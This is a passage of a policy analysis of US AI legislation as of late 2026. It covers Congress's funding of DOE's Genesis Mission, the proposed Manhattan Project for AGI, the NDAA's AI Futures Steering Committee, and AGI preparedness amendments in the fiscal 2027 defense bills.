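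- The Senate committee's draft, released in November, would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

The Senate ceiling is less than 40% of the request, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. The American Geophysical Union told its members that House appropriators said they supported the mission but wanted more detail about its costs and infrastructure (AGU 2026). The appropriators therefore object mainly to the size and structure of the request. As of 23 November, Congress had passed no fiscal 2027 funding for the mission, and DOE was operating at 2026 funding levels.

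Two larger sums often appear in descriptions of the mission, but neither is new money from Congress. Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to AI models and other support. Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the $5 billion announced in July will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That sum includes datasets and research facilities as well as grants. An NSF researcher may therefore find more money for projects that fit a Genesis challenge and less for others, even if NSF's total budget stays the same.

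### What the laboratories offer

DOE already has much of what a national AI science programme needs. It owns supercomputers, large experimental facilities and decades of data, and employs people who know how to use them. NAIRR, by contrast, mostly arranges access to equipment that others own. DOE also says it brought Lux, the mission's first new supercomputer, online at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in less than a year.

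The experimental facilities may matter as much as the computers. An AI model can generate thousands of candidate materials, but someone has to make and test the promising ones. A laboratory with robots, X-ray sources and computers on one site can feed each result back into the model quickly. Few universities could build such a site themselves.

DOE can also run a resource that scientists elsewhere will use. ITIF cites the Materials Project, a DOE-backed database of calculated material properties with more than 620,000 registered users. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the Office of Science supports 22,000 researchers at the national laboratories and more than 300 universities. These figures weaken the objection that a DOE programme would serve only its own staff, although the laboratories would still considerably influence who gets access and for what.

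DOE's experience with classified work is an advantage NSF cannot easily match. Weapons designers and university chemists may need similar computing methods, and DOE can develop them once and use them in both open and classified settings. This argument is most persuasive for NNSA's own challenges. It matters little for childhood cancer or crop science, where secrecy would mainly hinder research.

Supporters also cite competition with China. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the mission's ambition is warranted partly because China is matching or overtaking the United States in scientific publications, research facilities and AI-enabled discovery. Republicans who wrote to the energy secretary in April described a contest for dominance in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy (Representative Wittman's office, *Letter to Secretary Wright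 in Support of the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

Gil made the argument most forcefully in December 2025, when he told the House Science Committee that AI models already work 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, and that an adversary who adopted them first could be "1,000x better". Those speeds are for particular tasks. A whole research project also includes experiments, equipment and approvals, which take much longer to speed up. Even ASAP's sponsors cite gains of only 10 to 50 times in areas such as drug design, though gains of that size are still a good reason to move quickly.

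Local interests also play a part, since Chuck Fleischmann, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House subcommittee that funds DOE, represents Oak Ridge. According to Picon (2026), in *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill*, his bill would focus the department more than ever before on nuclear weapons, AI and computing, while cutting or moving money from renewable energy.

### Research cuts, diverted money and too many goals

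Democrats have mostly criticised the administration's wider treatment of science. At the December 2025 hearing, Deborah Ross of North Carolina welcomed the Genesis Mission but said that proposed budget cuts, terminated grants and the firing of "world-class scientists" would damage it. The administration had sought to cut the Office of Science's budget by $1.1 billion for fiscal 2026, but Congress refused.

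The fiscal 2027 request raised the same concern. Legis1, a legislative news site, reported that it would have cut the Office of Science by 13%. But total spending on the offices under Gil would have risen by $116 million to $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Newer offices would have grown while the established research programmes shrank. This objection is serious because the AI models depend on data and expertise from those programmes.

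Gil agrees that science needs more money. He told Wilkinson that a lack of funding limits the mission's impact and that he had spent months making the case to Congress. But the administration he serves has repeatedly asked Congress for less. Navin Girishankar of CSIS told Axios that the administration's goal of scientific leadership is hard to reconcile with four decades of falling public research spending.

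Gil has also disputed reports that his office is already diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The public figures do not show whether he is right. When DOE puts the Genesis name on an AI project it had already planned, as it seems to have done with some of the December 2025 awards, other researchers lose no funding. If it uses money meant for general physics or chemistry to fund a Genesis competition, scientists in those fields lose grants even though the department's total stays the same. Congress would need each programme's spending records from before and after the order to tell how much money has been relabelled and how much diverted.

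The number of challenges is also a weakness. With 33 goals across medicine, energy, space and weapons, DOE can always point to progress on some of them, and it will be hard to say whether the mission as a whole has succeeded. The mission's overall aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. When members asked Gil how to judge it, he suggested computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and the number of scientists who adopt the models. All four could improve without a corresponding rise in discoveries.

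Gil's best defence of the breadth is that each field needs its own data, prepared "discipline by discipline and field by field", after which many fields can share the same computers and software. He also assured the committee that DOE would avoid duplicating work at NSF, the Pentagon and other agencies, which he said wanted to use what DOE was building. A shared platform therefore makes sense, but it doesn't require DOE to pursue 33 goals at once. A shorter list, with a measurable result for each goal, would better help Congress decide whether to fund more.

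## The case for a defense role: AI in the defense authorization acts

While the NSF and DOE bills have waited in committee, Congress has passed several AI provisions for the Pentagon in the NDAA. They mostly require planning and oversight. A much bolder idea, a government crash programme to build AGI, has been before Congress since 2024, but no member appears to have introduced a bill to create it.

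### The Manhattan Project proposal

The idea came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program", modeled on the Army's secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

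Under the proposal, Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders first, so the project could get chips or electrical equipment ahead of other buyers.

The recommendation gives the Secretary of Defense no other task. It specifies no funding amount or lead agency, so a president could have put DOE in charge and still followed it. Trump's Genesis Mission order later also compared a DOE programme to the Manhattan Project, though that programme is aimed more at scientific research than at AGI.

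The Commission also gave two different standards for AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is far higher, and Congress would have needed to choose one to know when the programme had succeeded.

The Commission's main argument was competition with China, which it said was using technology to modernise its military rapidly and was subsidising AI and other industries. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

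Critics answered that the Commission wanted a militarised race on thin evidence, and that an arms race was one of the least safe ways to develop such powerful systems. They had a point about the evidence, since China's subsidies show that it wants to lead in AI, but not that it has a crash programme for AGI. The safety objection is also serious, because a government that fears losing has a reason to skip tests that would delay it. Supporters can reply that companies are racing anyway, and that a government project could protect its work better than those companies do.

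Two commissioners discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February. Axios found that members of Congress from both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China and had little interest in regulating AI. Despite these favourable conditions, the closest Congress has come to the proposal is an amendment asking the Pentagon to study a similar project.

### What Congress enacted for fiscal 2026

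Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The provision grew out of S. 2604, a separate bill from July 2025 that proposed a committee specifically on AGI, with the same deadline (Rounds, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*). AIP's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025) lists one cosponsor for the bill, a Democrat, and no action after introduction. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) links the bill to S. 2296, the Senate's defense bill for that year.

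Rounds's idea became law in less than five months, whereas versions of the CREATE AI Act, which he also sponsors, have been before Congress since 2023. Much of this difference in speed was due to the NDAA, though a planning committee is also cheaper and less contentious than a national computing resource.

The final law dropped AGI from the committee's name but kept it in the duties. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The committee must:

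- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI
- forecast how new models, chips and other technologies could lead to AGI
- assess any pursuit of AGI by adversaries and develop defenses against their use of it
- plan how commanders will oversee AI and override it when necessary
- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon will need.

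The deputy secretary of defense co-chairs the committee with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services, four under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* calls them "top brass", and they are senior enough to act on much of what they recommend. The Secretary may add representatives of defense innovation centers, which could bring in some university or company researchers. But the law gives no seat to NSF, DOE or NNSA, even though NNSA's laboratories already use AI in weapons work.

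The law requires the committee to meet at least every three months. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the committee exists or has met. The committee could be working in private, but the deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The law requires no further report, and the section expires at the end of 2027.

Section 1535 doesn't define AGI. The phrase about AI more advanced than any existing system doesn't help much, because it covers something different whenever a company releases a better model. A policy tied to particular abilities, such as planning a cyberattack without help, would stay useful longer.

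Section 224 of the same act provides for defense AI research institutes, which makes it the closest of these provisions to NSF's work. As with other authorizations, its funding requires a separate appropriation. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes several other sections, and the table compares the main ones.

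| Section | What it provides for | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | Defense AI research institutes | Research |
| 1512 | A security policy covering risks such as tampered training data | Protection |
| 1533 | A team to set standards for testing, developing and buying AI models | Oversight |
| 1534 | A task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for training and trying out AI | Development and testing |
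| 1535 | The AI Futures Steering Committee | Planning |

The sandboxes may help Pentagon staff build AI tools. None of these sections sets up a programme to build AGI.

### AI in the fiscal 2027 bills

The House and Senate have separate defense bills for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill in June, and MeriTalk described the AI provisions as "sweeping". In July the House added more AI provisions by voice vote, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a record of floor amendments. One requires the Pentagon to prioritize partnerships with universities that research AI, biotechnology or hypersonics. Another requires a strategy for spreading AI through the department and its suppliers. These amendments are about using AI and paying for research on it, and they don't mention AGI.

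The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote most of its bill behind closed doors. With Honor (2026), a group that supports veterans in Congress, listed two AGI proposals among the initial submissions for the bill. One would add China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The other would make the chief digital and AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. The committee did not have to accept either proposal.

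Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, offered the House a much more detailed version of the second idea. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the same officer. Its staff would run war games on how AGI could cause a national security crisis and plan how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and data-centre operators if one occurred. A new group of analysts would track Chinese military AI, and a classified research programme would develop countermeasures.

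The amendment also asks the Pentagon to assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI. The study would examine the project's size, location, staff, chain of command and protection against spies. It would consider questions that the Commission's recommendation left open, including who would be in charge, but it would not authorize the project.

Harrigan's text defines AGI, which section 1535 leaves undefined, as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many domains, including cyber offense, persuasion, research and self-improvement. It would also require the Pentagon to define tiers of AGI by what systems can do. The tiers would be a considerable improvement, since officials could prepare for a dangerous ability without first agreeing that a system counts as AGI.

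The House Rules Committee cleared the amendment for a floor vote as number 153. The committee's summary, based on information from the sponsor, mentions Chinese AI and preparedness against adversaries but not AGI or the proposed study. A member who read only the summary would have missed the most ambitious part. The House still had to vote to add the amendment to the bill, and negotiators from the two chambers could remove it after that.

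Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, was more concerned about the Pentagon's own use of AI. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed a review of "catastrophic and other significant risks" from the department's purchase, development and use of advanced systems. Harrigan's amendment includes training in AI safety for senior leaders, but it is mainly about foreign threats.

Neither defense bill has become law. The House passed H.R. 8800 in July, after rejecting its first plan for debating the bill in June by 224 votes to 198. The Senate has not passed S. 4784. A vote to begin debate failed, but the majority leader kept open the option of trying again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Since fiscal 1977, Congress has enacted the defense bill an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, or in mid-November. Leaders could still negotiate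 a final text from the House bill and the Senate committee's version, as they did for fiscal 2025.

### How the defense bill reaches DOE

The NDAA also authorizes DOE's nuclear weapons work, so the Armed Services committees help decide what AI research NNSA does. The House committee's bill would authorize $32.76 billion for NNSA, according to Salem's *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others* (2026).

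An amendment the House Rules Committee cleared for a vote would make NNSA the government's technical lead on nuclear forensics, which traces nuclear material or explosion debris to its source. The Genesis Mission has an AI challenge on the same subject. If Congress adopted the amendment, NNSA would have a stronger claim to lead that research, even though the science committees oversee most of DOE's civilian work.

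Another would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of "any National Laboratory", with exceptions for permanent residents and authorized laboratory staff. It would cover laboratories that do open science as well as those that design weapons. A defense bill could therefore affect who takes part in civilian AI research at DOE without mentioning AI.

### Everyone argues from security

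Sponsors of civilian bills also cite China and national security, as Young does for NAIRR. A national security commission inspired the Web of Biological Data Act, and the Genesis Mission's computing platform has "Security" in its name.

Members disagree more about how research makes the country secure. Obernolte wants to open advanced research to people outside the large companies. Harrigan wants the Pentagon to limit the spread of AI systems that would pose a "grave national security threat" if an adversary acquired them. These aims are partly compatible, since a university can study crop pests on a shared computer while a secure facility guards a dangerous model. They conflict when the same research could both improve science and help an attacker.

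The defense committees also put more emphasis on military strength. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page has summaries of its bill with titles such as "Delivering Lethal Capabilities for Warfighters" and "Deterring China". But military advantage is not their only concern, since the law they helped write on the AI steering committee calls for "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails".

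### Should the Pentagon lead?

The best argument for putting the Pentagon in charge is its long experience of protecting secrets from foreign spies. A foreign government that stole an advanced model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could use the model without paying to develop it. But DOE's weapons laboratories have that experience too, and section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act already directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage. Companies and other agencies can follow such guidance without having the Pentagon run their research.

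Strict secrecy could also harm science. Harrigan's amendment suggests borrowing from DOE's rules for Restricted Data, a legal category for nuclear weapons information that can apply even to private work. Similar rules for AI might stop a university from publishing a result that other scientists need. For instance, the NAIRR study that found a weakness in AI coding assistants can help the companies that make them only if those companies can read it.

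Speed is a weaker argument. The NDAA is a quick way to pass a provision, and a DX rating could speed up deliveries, but the Pentagon often takes a long time to buy and use new technology, which could also delay a new AI program. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" while recommending a record annual defense budget.

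The Pentagon has the largest budget. The $430 million a year that the NAIRR task force proposed is about 0.04% of what Senate appropriators recommended for the Pentagon. But neither section 1535 nor Harrigan's amendment authorizes a specific sum, and AI research would have to compete with weapons for funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $47.2 billion for munitions alone, about five times NSF's whole budget.

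Military priorities would probably shape the research as well. Harrigan would put the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, in charge of preparing for AGI. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that he wanted to explain how his office was equipping the department's most operationally demanding work. His office would have to prepare for AGI while also supplying tools to today's forces, and the more urgent work could easily crowd out the long-term research.

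Defense money can still support civilian science when Congress insists. The Pentagon runs the Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs, which fund research into cancer and other diseases, and it pays for basic research at universities. These programs are a good reason to let the Pentagon contribute to a national effort, but not to put it in charge, because scientists working on childhood cancer or crop pests would always have to justify their projects' place in a military budget.

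Recruitment would also be difficult, because classified work normally requires US citizenship, which would exclude many of the foreign scientists at American universities and AI companies. To help attract experts, Harrigan's amendment would create a special hiring authority, arrange staff exchanges with AI companies and require yearly reports on unfilled posts and pay. Those measures would help the Pentagon compete for Americans, but they would not open classified projects to most foreign researchers, including those from allied countries.
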